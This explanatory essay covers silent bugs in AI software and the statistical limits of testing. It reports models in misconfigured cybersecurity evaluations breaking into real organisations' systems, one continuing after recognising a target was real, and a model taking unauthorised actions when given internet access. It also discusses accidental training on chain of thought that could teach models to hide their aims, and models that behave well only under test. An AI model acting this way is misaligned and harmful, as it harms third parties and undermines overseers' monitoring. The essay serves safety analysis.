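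The libraries that supply a framework's basic operations have the same problem. A common test runs an operation on two kinds of processor and compares the results, but it misses a bug that makes both results wrong in the same way. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries via Versatile and Controlled Bug Transfer* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, 96 percent of which this comparison would have missed. The paper's tool, TransFuzz, has a language model read old bug reports and write tests for similar operations, along with a rule for judging each result. The language model then reviews the findings to remove false alarms. Because TransFuzz starts from old reports, it is less likely to find kinds of bugs that nobody has reported.

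### Tools that check a training run

Nobody can say what score a model should reach, so tools for finding silent bugs check smaller parts of the program's behavior whose correct result is known. Different tools get that correct result from different sources.

In TTrace, Haitian Jiang and colleagues check a training program that runs on many processors against a single-processor version of the same model, because it is easier to write correct code for one processor than for hundreds. They give both programs the same starting parameters and data, run each for one training step, and compare the tables of numbers at every stage. Two correct programs rarely agree exactly, because computers round their results, and splitting up the work changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

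TTrace first runs the reference program twice, the second time with random changes to its input about the size of a rounding error. This shows how much harmless differences grow as they pass through the model. The tool then calculates ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖, the size of the difference between a table A from the reference and the matching table B from the program under test, relative to the size of A. It reports a bug when this is larger than rounding can explain. In the two cases that the researchers plotted, the bugs caused errors roughly 100 times the basic rounding error of the number format. To find the source of a bug, TTrace gives matching parts of the two programs identical inputs, so that a mistake in one part cannot spread to the next.

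TTrace detected all eleven known silent bugs that the researchers reproduced from Megatron-LM and a related NVIDIA library. It also found three new ones, which NVIDIA confirmed. It detected the word-lookup bug in 54 seconds, while watching the loss took 6 hours and 40 minutes. But the method requires a version of the model small enough to run on one processor. It cannot detect a mistake that both programs share, such as a badly chosen loss, or one that appears only after many steps. Because it gives both programs the same data, it also cannot detect errors in that data.

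TrainCheck, from the team that described the BLOOM bug, records what happens in working programs, such as tutorials and other well-made examples. From these records it infers rules that should hold during training and the conditions under which they apply, then checks new training runs for violations. For BLOOM, the relevant rule would be that copies of an unsplit layer stay identical across processors.

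To design TrainCheck, Yuxuan Jiang and colleagues collected 88 silent errors with known causes. About a third came from users' own code and another third from frameworks, with the rest mostly in mathematical operations, hardware and compilers. They reproduced 20 errors, and TrainCheck caught 18 of them within one training step. Existing methods caught two, according to the University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025). TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs, all since confirmed. It looks for incorrect code, not poor choices of settings, which can also spoil a model without an error message.

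Rules from earlier programs may not cover a new kind of model. Wen and colleagues point out that when a framework first supports a new model, all of its runs share the new code, so comparing one run with another can miss a mistake in that code. Amazon's system, Plumbline, therefore compares each part of a run with something from outside the code under test, such as the model's official files or an independent recalculation of the loss. In September and October 2026 it found 61 problems in combinations of five models and three frameworks, and 32 of them were silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed a test of stable training. Comparing individual parts with a reference was the first method to reveal 29 of the 32, and watching whole runs was the first to reveal one.

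Of the 61 problems, 28 appeared in parts specific to a particular model, such as a new way of compressing its parameters. This fits the argument that new code has more bugs, but Amazon's team was looking at newly supported models and had no mature ones for comparison. The system could not check the layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash because the independent implementation it needed did not exist. It also misses mistakes in code that a framework shares with the reference.

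The quickest of these tools needs no reference program. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) describes 18 checks for properties that almost any model should have. For example, a model's answer about one image should not depend on which other images it processes at the same time. The tool replaces one image and checks that the answers for the others stay the same. This check exposed a bug in GCViT, an image model in a popular library, that caused it to mix information from different images. A full set of checks typically takes about a second.

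Gwardys tested the tool by putting 17 kinds of silent bug into 191 models that had not been used to develop it. The tool detected 78 percent of the bugs. A commonly recommended check, which tests whether a model can memorise a single batch of examples, detected 22 percent, because a model can ignore part of its input or mix up its examples and still memorise a batch.

The results for real bugs were much less encouraging. Gwardys found 27 silent bugs in two collections gathered by other researchers, and 21 of them were out of the tool's reach, in places like the data loading, the training loop, the compiler or the communication between processors. He concludes that most silent bugs lie outside the model itself. This is plausible, and the Amazon and Michigan studies point the same way, but 27 is a small number and Gwardys sorted the bugs alone. Eighteen of them also came from the TrainCheck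 collection, which drew heavily on reports about frameworks and so was likely to contain many bugs outside the model. The gap between the two tests is a reason to be cautious about all such detection rates. The 78 percent applies to bugs that Gwardys chose to insert, in the part of the program his tool can examine.

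## Faults that AI companies found after release

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not usually publish technical details about its servers. It made an exception in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), after users had complained for weeks about bad answers, and it has since disclosed mistakes in its training code and test environments too. Most of the well-documented bugs in recent AI systems come from Anthropic, probably because it is more willing to publish them rather than because it has unusually many.

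### Scoring code that could read the model's reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to hide a model's chain of thought from the program that scores its attempts in reinforcement learning, because researchers read the reasoning for signs that the model intends to misbehave. If bad-looking reasoning lowered the score, the model might stop writing down its bad intentions and still act on them.

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to Claude Opus 4.5's system card (a report that accompanies a new model), clarifying that it still did not train on the chain of thought. Four months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that the company had accidentally broken this rule. A technical error had given the scoring code access to the chain of thought in about 8 percent of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to a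 small group of customers. The error affected office work, tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics problems.

The same error had affected the training of two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It also affected 7.8 percent of the episodes for a later model, Opus 4.7, according to a comment on the programmers' forum Hacker News that quotes that model's system card. In the passage disclosing the error, Anthropic did not say when it began or when it was found. But Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so the error was in the training code more than a month before the disclosure, and perhaps much longer.

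Nobody knows how much the error changed the models. Anthropic thinks it plausible that Mythos Preview became somewhat better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without writing it down, but does not know whether the effect was significant.

An example with invented numbers shows why this weakens later safety evidence. Suppose researchers think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous aim, and a 90 percent chance that such an aim, if it exists, would show up in the chain-of-thought samples they read. If they find nothing, the chance that the model has a dangerous aim falls to about 1 percent. But if training has taught the model not to write about such aims, and the chance of one showing up is only 30 percent, the same clean result lowers the estimate only to about 7 percent. Researchers who don't know about the bug will still believe it is about 1 percent.

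Bad behaviour also becomes harder to interpret. Researchers might see a model do something harmful and take it for an honest mistake because its chain of thought (CoT) showed no bad intention, as the AI safety group Redwood Research argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

There had been earlier exposures. A separate technical error let the scoring process see the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01 percent of samples, most of them near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, seemingly because it had not decided whether avoiding this was a priority. The two errors in Opus 4.6 were bugs, because the code did something its developers did not intend. The exposure in Opus 4 is harder to classify because it is unclear what Anthropic intended.

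Redwood Research speculates that the larger error arose because many teams were building training tasks in parallel and nobody had the job of checking all of them for this mistake. It estimates that a person could have noticed the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 within a few hours by reading 100 random examples of what the scoring code received. If 8 percent of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random episodes include at least one faulty one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9 percent, though the person would also have had to know that the chain of thought wasn't supposed to be there. For the smaller error, with a rate below 0.01 percent, the chance is no more than about 1 percent, so finding it would have required an automatic check.

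Redwood also says, in Anthropic's favour, that the company did not rely much on readable reasoning when it argued that Mythos Preview was safe, so the error damaged a less important part of its case. One of the article's authors believes that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, but thinks these accidents are not the main cause. He suspects that ordinary training on the models' answers spills over into their reasoning.

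### A small effect that might still matter

OpenAI made a similar mistake when it let graders read the chain of thought during part of the training of several recent models. A grader is a language model that scores an attempt, and the score helps determine the reward. OpenAI found the mistake after it built a system to detect such exposure automatically and ran it on past training runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of the attempts.

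OpenAI then looked for signs of damage and found that seeing the chain of thought made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores. The model's monitorability score, which measures how well someone can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, also stayed fairly constant through the affected part of training. OpenAI repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that the exposure had not affected its monitorability score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

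Redwood Research accepts that this rules out a large, obvious effect, but argues that a much smaller one could still matter. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish to gain power in 0.1 percent of the attempts that the affected grader scored, and the grader penalized only those attempts. That would be 1.5 percent × 0.1 percent, or 15 attempts in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning this wish while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, so the monitorability score would not change.

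Even fifteen tokens in a million could be enough to teach a model something, because training runs are so large. If the whole run involved ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer supposes it might have, this share would come to 150 million tokens.

Comparing graders could not rule out such an effect either. Some graders saw the reasoning and others did not. The two kinds agreed about as often as two versions of a grader that did not see it agreed when OpenAI worded their instructions slightly differently. Redwood guesses that those two versions disagreed 3 percent of the time. If so, an extra 1 percent of disagreement could go unnoticed.

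In several experiments, OpenAI deliberately let graders judge the chain of thought. Nearly all of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model, and the features of the reasoning that OpenAI measured did not change. Redwood finds this convincing for those features, but thinks a model might learn to hide a rare remark about its aims much faster than it would learn, for example, to sound more confident.

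Redwood's overall judgement is fairly reassuring. The reviewer says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern that news of the error would otherwise have caused, and that there is perhaps a 3 percent chance that the models learned to hide aims of this sort. Even if they did, their reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action as they carried it out, and the main loss would be evidence about their aims.

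That judgement depends partly on trust in OpenAI. The company showed Redwood a draft and added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing, but it kept some information private, including the amount of computing power used in training. The reviewer writes that the evidence would not convince anyone who assumed that OpenAI was selecting facts to make itself look good. The reviewer also warns against focusing too much on this one mistake, because a model's reasoning can become unreliable in other ways, such as training on the output of earlier, flawed models.

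### Three server bugs at once

A model can also give bad answers when nothing is wrong with its training but the software that runs it for users has bugs. This software chooses a server, calculates the probability of each possible next token and picks a token. In August 2025, Anthropic had bugs in all three steps.

The earliest bug began on 5 August, when Anthropic started sending some requests for its model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread work among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the previous message,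 so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September.

On 25 August, Anthropic engineers misconfigured one type of server. The error occasionally gave nonsensical tokens a high probability, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer. Anthropic rolled back the change on 2 September.

The remaining bug was in a compiler made by another company, and Anthropic exposed it while trying to fix something else:

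1. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the servers sometimes dropped the most probable token, even when the settings required them to choose it. They added a workaround.
2. They later traced this to number formats. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so different parts of the program could disagree about which token was most probable.
3. In late August 2025, they deployed new code that corrected the mismatch. They removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer necessary.
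4. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. For some model configurations and some numbers of simultaneous requests, this method returned completely wrong results.

The compiler bug was hard to study because it came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed that the bug had affected one model, Haiku 3.5. Anthropic rolled back the change for Opus 3 only on 12 September, after users reported similar problems. The engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, so they do not know if it affected that model, but they rolled back the change there as a precaution.

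Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations to catch this kind of problem, and it released changes to a small group of users first. Anthropic explains that these checks missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged model could still score well. Users began to complain in early August, but their complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the company did not investigate until late in the month. Its privacy rules also limited when engineers could read the affected conversations. The three bugs overlapped and caused different symptoms on different servers, so the reports did not point to any one cause.

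### The same trouble again in Claude Code

After these bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on the systems that customers use. The following spring, users of Claude Code complained again that the model had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three separate changes and explains that the company's own use and evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems.

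One of the changes was clearly a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to why it made an edit. On 26 March 2026, engineers released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. Instead, the program deleted old reasoning on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had started. Users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after releasing it.

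The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews, tests of individual parts, tests of the whole program, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, which the tests evidently did not cover well. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most sessions. According to InfoQ (2026), the staff were also using different versions of the program from the public one. After engineers started looking, they needed more than a week to find the cause.

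Anthropic had made the other two changes on purpose. On 4 March it reduced the default amount of reasoning to make the model faster, and it reversed this on 7 April because users preferred better answers. On 16 April it told the model to keep its messages short. It had tested this instruction for weeks without finding a problem, but scores later fell by 3 percent on one evaluation in a broader set, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. Both changes worked as intended, so they were bad decisions rather than bugs, though a user could not have told the difference.

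InfoQ reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, tried to measure the decline independently by analysing 6,852 Claude Code session files. She found that the model had shifted from studying a problem before editing towards editing straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but it describes similar symptoms.

The harm from these server and product bugs is hard to estimate. Anthropic could stop the bad answers by rolling back a change, but a rollback does not remove faulty code that a programmer has already copied into another product, and nobody has counted how often programmers did this.

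### Tests that were connected to the internet

Before releasing a model, companies test whether it can break into computers. They usually run these tests in an isolated environment with fictional targets. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that some of these environments had not been isolated, and that models had used the outside connection to get into the systems of three real organisations.

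The fault was in the configuration of the environments, which an outside company, Irregular, had built. Anthropic had told the model in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines had live access. In the most serious case, a model reached a database that contained several hundred rows of real data.

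The earliest of the three incidents took place in April, but Anthropic did not find any of them until 24 July. It started to look only because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that some of its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and notified the organisations on 27 July. It could reach two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

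The review covered 141,006 test runs, six of which had reached real organisations. Someone reading 1,000 of these runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding any of the six. Checking the configuration directly would have been more effective. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began, and monitoring the tests while they ran, would have helped expose the problem sooner.

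The first review missed a set of test runs that included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it about seven months later, in August, while collecting records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The same partner had built the environment, and the same kind of misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of roughly 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

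METR (2026), another evaluator, reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of models hacking into outside organisations. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and records, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

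It is unclear how much the misconfiguration was to blame. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had received false information about where they were. But it reported that the models behaved differently when there were signs that a target was real. Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise, while a newer research model stopped. The misconfiguration gave all of them internet access, but it does not explain why only one stopped.

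By September, Anthropic's emphasis had changed. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the company was most concerned about reckless behaviour by Mythos 5. The IT firm noze argues in *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* that the September assessment contradicts Anthropic's July explanation.

A separate case suggests that the misconfiguration was only part of the cause. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during its own tests, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Correcting the configuration would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, but it would not have changed how the model behaves when it has access.

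### How much the errors matter

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that the errors it had found in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes did not pose significant safety risks for a model as capable as Mythos Preview. It added that the standard of rigour these errors reflected would not be enough for more capable future models.

Redwood Research largely agrees about the present. It says the main effect of the training errors is somewhat less reason to trust the reasoning of models that aren't very dangerous anyway. It does not consider the errors typical of Anthropic's safety work, since it thinks the company takes more care over the parts that matter most to its safety case. But it criticizes Anthropic for letting the exposure keep happening when one person might have prevented it with a couple of weeks of work. It argues that mistakes of this type could be fatal with more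 powerful systems, and will become more likely as companies hand more of the development to AI. An AI system that has learned to do well on whatever its developers check may overlook a mistake that nobody checks for.

Redwood's estimate of the cost is an outside guess, and any bug looks easy to find in hindsight. The repetition is harder to excuse, because Anthropic had a written rule against training on the chain of thought and broke it through at least two separate errors.

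None of these bugs is known to have done irreparable harm, but they weaken the expectation that small failures will give warning, which is one reason for estimating that q (the chance that a surviving bug does such harm before anyone notices) is very low. The first break-in happened in January, and nobody acted on it because nobody knew about it. The training error was worse in this respect, because it may have damaged one of the ways researchers would notice a dangerous model.

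Anthropic could not consider the January break-in when it made its judgement in April, because it did not discover the break-in until August. In the system card for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

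## What testing can and cannot show

Anthropic's tests missed the bug in Claude Code because they evidently covered too few sessions that had been idle, and better tests might have caught it. But even tests that match real use perfectly can miss a bug if it is rare. A short calculation gives a limit on what any number of successful tests can show.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a random input with probability p, and each test uses a new input of the kind that real users would send. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, so the chance of passing n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees n passes and no failures cannot work out p, but can rule out large values, because if (1 − p)ⁿ were below 0.05, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty.

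If a system passes all n tests, the 95 percent upper bound on its probability of failure per test is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is the value of p at which n independent tests would all pass 5 percent of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. After a thousand tests without a failure, the bound is about 0.3 percent, and lowering it to 0.03 percent takes about ten thousand.

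The 95 percent means that a system whose failure probability p is above the bound of 3/n would fail at least one of the n tests at least 95 percent of the time. This does not give p a 95 percent chance of being below 3/n, because that chance also depends on how likely values above 3/n were before testing.

Suppose a chatbot has a bug that one request in ten million triggers. If the company runs a million tests, its chance of seeing the bug is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000, or about 10 percent. If the chatbot then serves a billion requests a day, the bug will cause about 100 failures a day. The company would have needed about 30 million tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the bug before deployment, and users will send that many requests in the first 43 minutes.

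Most bugs that testing misses are tolerable, because somebody notices a failure and an engineer fixes the code. An irreparable failure matters even if it happens only once. Suppose a system will handle N requests over its lifetime, and its makers want no more than a 1 percent chance that it ever fails in this way. The chance of failure on each request must then be below about 0.01/N. By the rule of three, showing this takes 300N clean tests, which is 300 times as many requests as the system will ever handle, whether N is a thousand or a trillion.

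### A billion hours without a failure

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI companies did. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the best-known requirement of this sort, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation for civil airliners. They point out that even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

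By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this standard takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, gives an even larger number because it starts from a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that only just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that the cost rarely allows more than ten.

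There seemed to be a way around this. Programmers do not just test a program and write down the result. They fix each bug they find, so the program improves, and a statistician can extend the trend to estimate how reliable it has become. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the removal of its first bug, and on only 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once programmers had removed 23 bugs. But the later bugs would be so rare that waiting for the 23rd to show itself would take about 340,000 years. (That this matches the earlier figure is a coincidence.)

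Testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a military command system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

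These methods also tend to assume that every fix works. A fix can introduce a new bug or expose an old one, as happened when Anthropic removed the workaround that had been hiding its compiler bug. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a bad fix could make a program worse by any amount, and that running the program for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to be confident in a fix. For safety-critical software, the count of failure-free hours therefore more or less restarts with every change, and AI companies change their software constantly.

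Even a company with a good record may produce an unreliable system next time. Littlewood and Strigini consider a team whose method has produced a sufficiently reliable system n times out of n. If nobody knew anything about the method beforehand, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is about 92 percent, which is high for most purposes but leaves an 8 percent chance that the next system falls short. The estimate is also optimistic because it treats the new project as similar to the old ones, and there is no accepted way to measure how similar two software projects are.

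### How far the impossibility goes

Very reliable software can exist, but it is hard to know whether a particular program is that reliable before it goes into use. Littlewood and Strigini mention telephone switches in the United States that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. People sometimes remember these two papers as proof that nobody can make software reliable, or that nobody can measure how reliable it is, but neither paper shows that.

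The limit is also much less severe for systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day, and a tester can run ten a second, the 1.14 million years shrink to 1.3 years. An AI system that made one irreversible decision a day for ten years would make about 3,650 decisions, so testing it on 300 times that number would take about 1.1 million tests. A computer could run that many, but somebody would have to invent 1.1 million realistic situations and judge the decision in each. Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

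Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though this is unlikely to be practical in every case. He worries that, because safety standards cannot require a number that most projects could not supply, a team that merely follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk when it could have supplied one.

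Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), complaining that other writers kept crediting them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They had never set one, and they called the idea that all systems share the same limit absurd. Computers had become fast and cheap enough for engineers to simulate very long tests, but Littlewood and Strigini thought this shifted the doubt to whether the software that runs the tests and the means of judging the results can be trusted.

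They still thought their basic message was right. Requirements had become stricter, but the methods for checking them had not improved as much. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was required to have at most a one-in-ten-million chance of failing each time it had to act. For a newer reactor design proposed in Britain, the limit was one in a billion.

### What 271 million miles have shown

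Self-driving cars are a more recent example. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate in *Driving to Safety* that it would take 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that self-driving cars do no worse. (The rule of three gives the same answer, 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million.) A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One company has since driven almost exactly that far.

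That is the best case, in which nobody dies. If the cars kill people at about the same rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars, and about 96 people would die during the testing. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving them before release.

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. This does not refute Kalra and Paddock, because the cars drove those miles in service on public streets, and the evidence was supposed to be gathered before deployment.

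At least one death occurred during these miles. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove away, according to tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. If this counts as a failure, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Even with no other deaths, the data would then allow a rate of up to 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which is higher than the human rate. So we can't tell from these miles whether the cars are more or less dangerous than human drivers, and Clubic also reports that Waymo has too few miles to separate out fatal crashes.

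The same miles are enough to measure more common failures. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles up to March 2026, compared with 0.23 for human drivers on comparable streets. These are the company's own calculations, and they exclude freeways. But an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile over an earlier 50 million miles, according to Clubic. There is good evidence that these cars injure fewer people, but evidence about deaths is still limited. A bug that caused a rare but deadly mistake could barely affect the injury figures.

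### Adding what people knew before the tests

Testers nearly always know something about a system apart from its test results, such as how simple it is and how carefully its developers worked. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. Before testing, the tester gives each possible failure rate a probability (the prior). If the system passes, the tester multiplies each probability by the chance that a system with that failure rate would have passed, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

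Littlewood and Strigini used this method in 1993 and found that it mostly confirmed the problem. If a tester starts out knowing nothing about a system, and it runs for a time t₀ without failing, its probability of surviving a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without failure, the odds of it surviving another thousand are therefore only even. A tester who starts out strongly believing that the system is reliable can still believe it after the test, but that confidence comes mainly from the initial belief. In one of their examples, a tester who wants even odds that a system will last a million hours, after testing it for a thousand, must essentially have believed this before the test.

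Conservative Bayesian inference is a family of methods that makes better use of limited knowledge. Few people could justify a probability for every possible failure rate, so the tester states only one or two beliefs they can defend. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs. If the beliefs are justified, the answer can be too pessimistic but not too optimistic.

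An engineer might believe that the program has a 90 percent chance of containing no bug that could cause the failure in question. In their later article, Littlewood and Strigini call this a probability of perfection, and argue that good programming practice is really evidence for this. Careful review and proof are meant to remove bugs altogether, and they provide little evidence about whether a program fails once in a million hours or once in a billion.

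Let θ be the probability, before testing, that the system has no faults. To test the claim that the failure probability is no higher than p, the worst-case assumption is that a faulty system's failure probability is just above p, where the claim is false but the system has the best chance of passing. After n passes, confidence in the claim is at least θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ). If θ is 90 percent, reaching 99 percent confidence takes about 2.4/p passes, compared with 4.6/p from tests alone. This saves about half the testing, but a claim of no more than one failure in a billion hours would still take more than two billion hours to test.

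The method is much more useful for estimating the chance that the system will get through a given period of future use. The table gives this chance after a clean test.

| Length of future use | Knowing nothing beforehand | 90% chance of no such bug, worst case otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the test | 50% | 97% |
| Ten times the test | 9% | 93% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 90% |

The difference arises because a program without the bug will never fail in this way, and the test makes it unlikely that the program has a bug that shows up often. The last row also shows that the test adds nothing over a long enough time. The guarantee falls back to the 90 percent that the tester started with, because the program could have a bug too rare for the test to find.

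The conclusion therefore depends on the evidence for the 90 percent figure. Littlewood and Strigini complained that the industry had collected little evidence on how well its practices work, including how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Ninety percent might be defensible for a nuclear shutdown system, which they say could in principle be a few lines of code with no operating system. A large AI system runs on frameworks and compilers in which researchers keep finding silent bugs, so nobody could justify claiming a 90 percent chance that it has no bugs. A claim about one kind of failure would be more reasonable, for example that a small, separate program that can cut off a model's internet access has no bug that would stop it from working.

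This is a reason to design systems that are easy to check. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers can analyse a system's reliability accurately only if they have to consider few interacting parts together and those parts interact in simple ways. Designers can control the number of parts, at least in the small programs that guard a large model, even if they can do little about the model itself.

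### Tests that differ from real use

The calculations so far, including the Bayesian ones, assume that each kind of input is as common in testing as in real use. Littlewood and Strigini say that some industrial teams have managed this. But they stress that a reliability figure applies to a program only in a particular environment. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and in 1993 they knew of no way to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another.

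If the tests leave out a kind of request that makes up 1 percent of real use, running more tests of the same kinds will not reveal a bug that only those requests trigger. Ariane 5's guidance software passed rigorous tests that did not include the rocket's new trajectory. AI developers can test a new model on past requests from real users, which helps with the uses people have already found. This helps less when the model can do new things, because people will ask it for things they never asked of the previous one. A thousand rewordings of one question also reveal much less than a thousand different questions, although they count as a thousand tests.

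A low average failure rate also gives little protection against the users who try to make an AI system fail. The rule of three treats inputs as random, but an attacker can try many inputs and keep the one that works. If a filter lets through one dangerous request in a million, an attacker whose program sends a million different requests has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once, and can then tell others how to do it.

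A system may also behave differently because someone is testing it. This happens with ordinary software. Anthropic's compiler bug, for example, could disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools. A company may also test a model on one type of server and then run it for customers on several types.

Testing an AI model is harder because the model may recognise a test from its contents. In Anthropic's accidentally connected cybersecurity tests, one model behaved better once it saw signs that its target was real. A model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking would be more worrying. Its probability of failure in tests would differ from its probability of failure in use, and running more tests would only give a more precise estimate of how often it fails in tests.

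Such behaviour would be learned, and need not involve a bug. It still matters for finding bugs, because developers often discover mistakes in their training code from how the finished model behaves.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Counting failures requires a test oracle, which is a way to tell whether a program's output is correct. Many programs have no practical oracle, either because the right answer takes too much work to determine or because the program exists to find answers that people don't have. Software engineers call this the oracle problem.

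Even for car crashes, the failure rate depends on which crashes are counted. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* describes how researchers compared robotaxis with human drivers, who do not report every scrape to the police. The researchers had to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each robotaxi crash, and estimated that this was likely for only 22 percent of 736 crashes. Deciding whether the motorcyclist's death should count against Waymo requires a similar judgment.

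With a chatbot, the oracle that judges each answer is usually a person or another AI model, and both make mistakes. If the judge recognises only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests rises from 3/n to 6/n, which is bad but manageable. If the judge never recognises some kind of failure, clean tests put no bound on how often it occurs.

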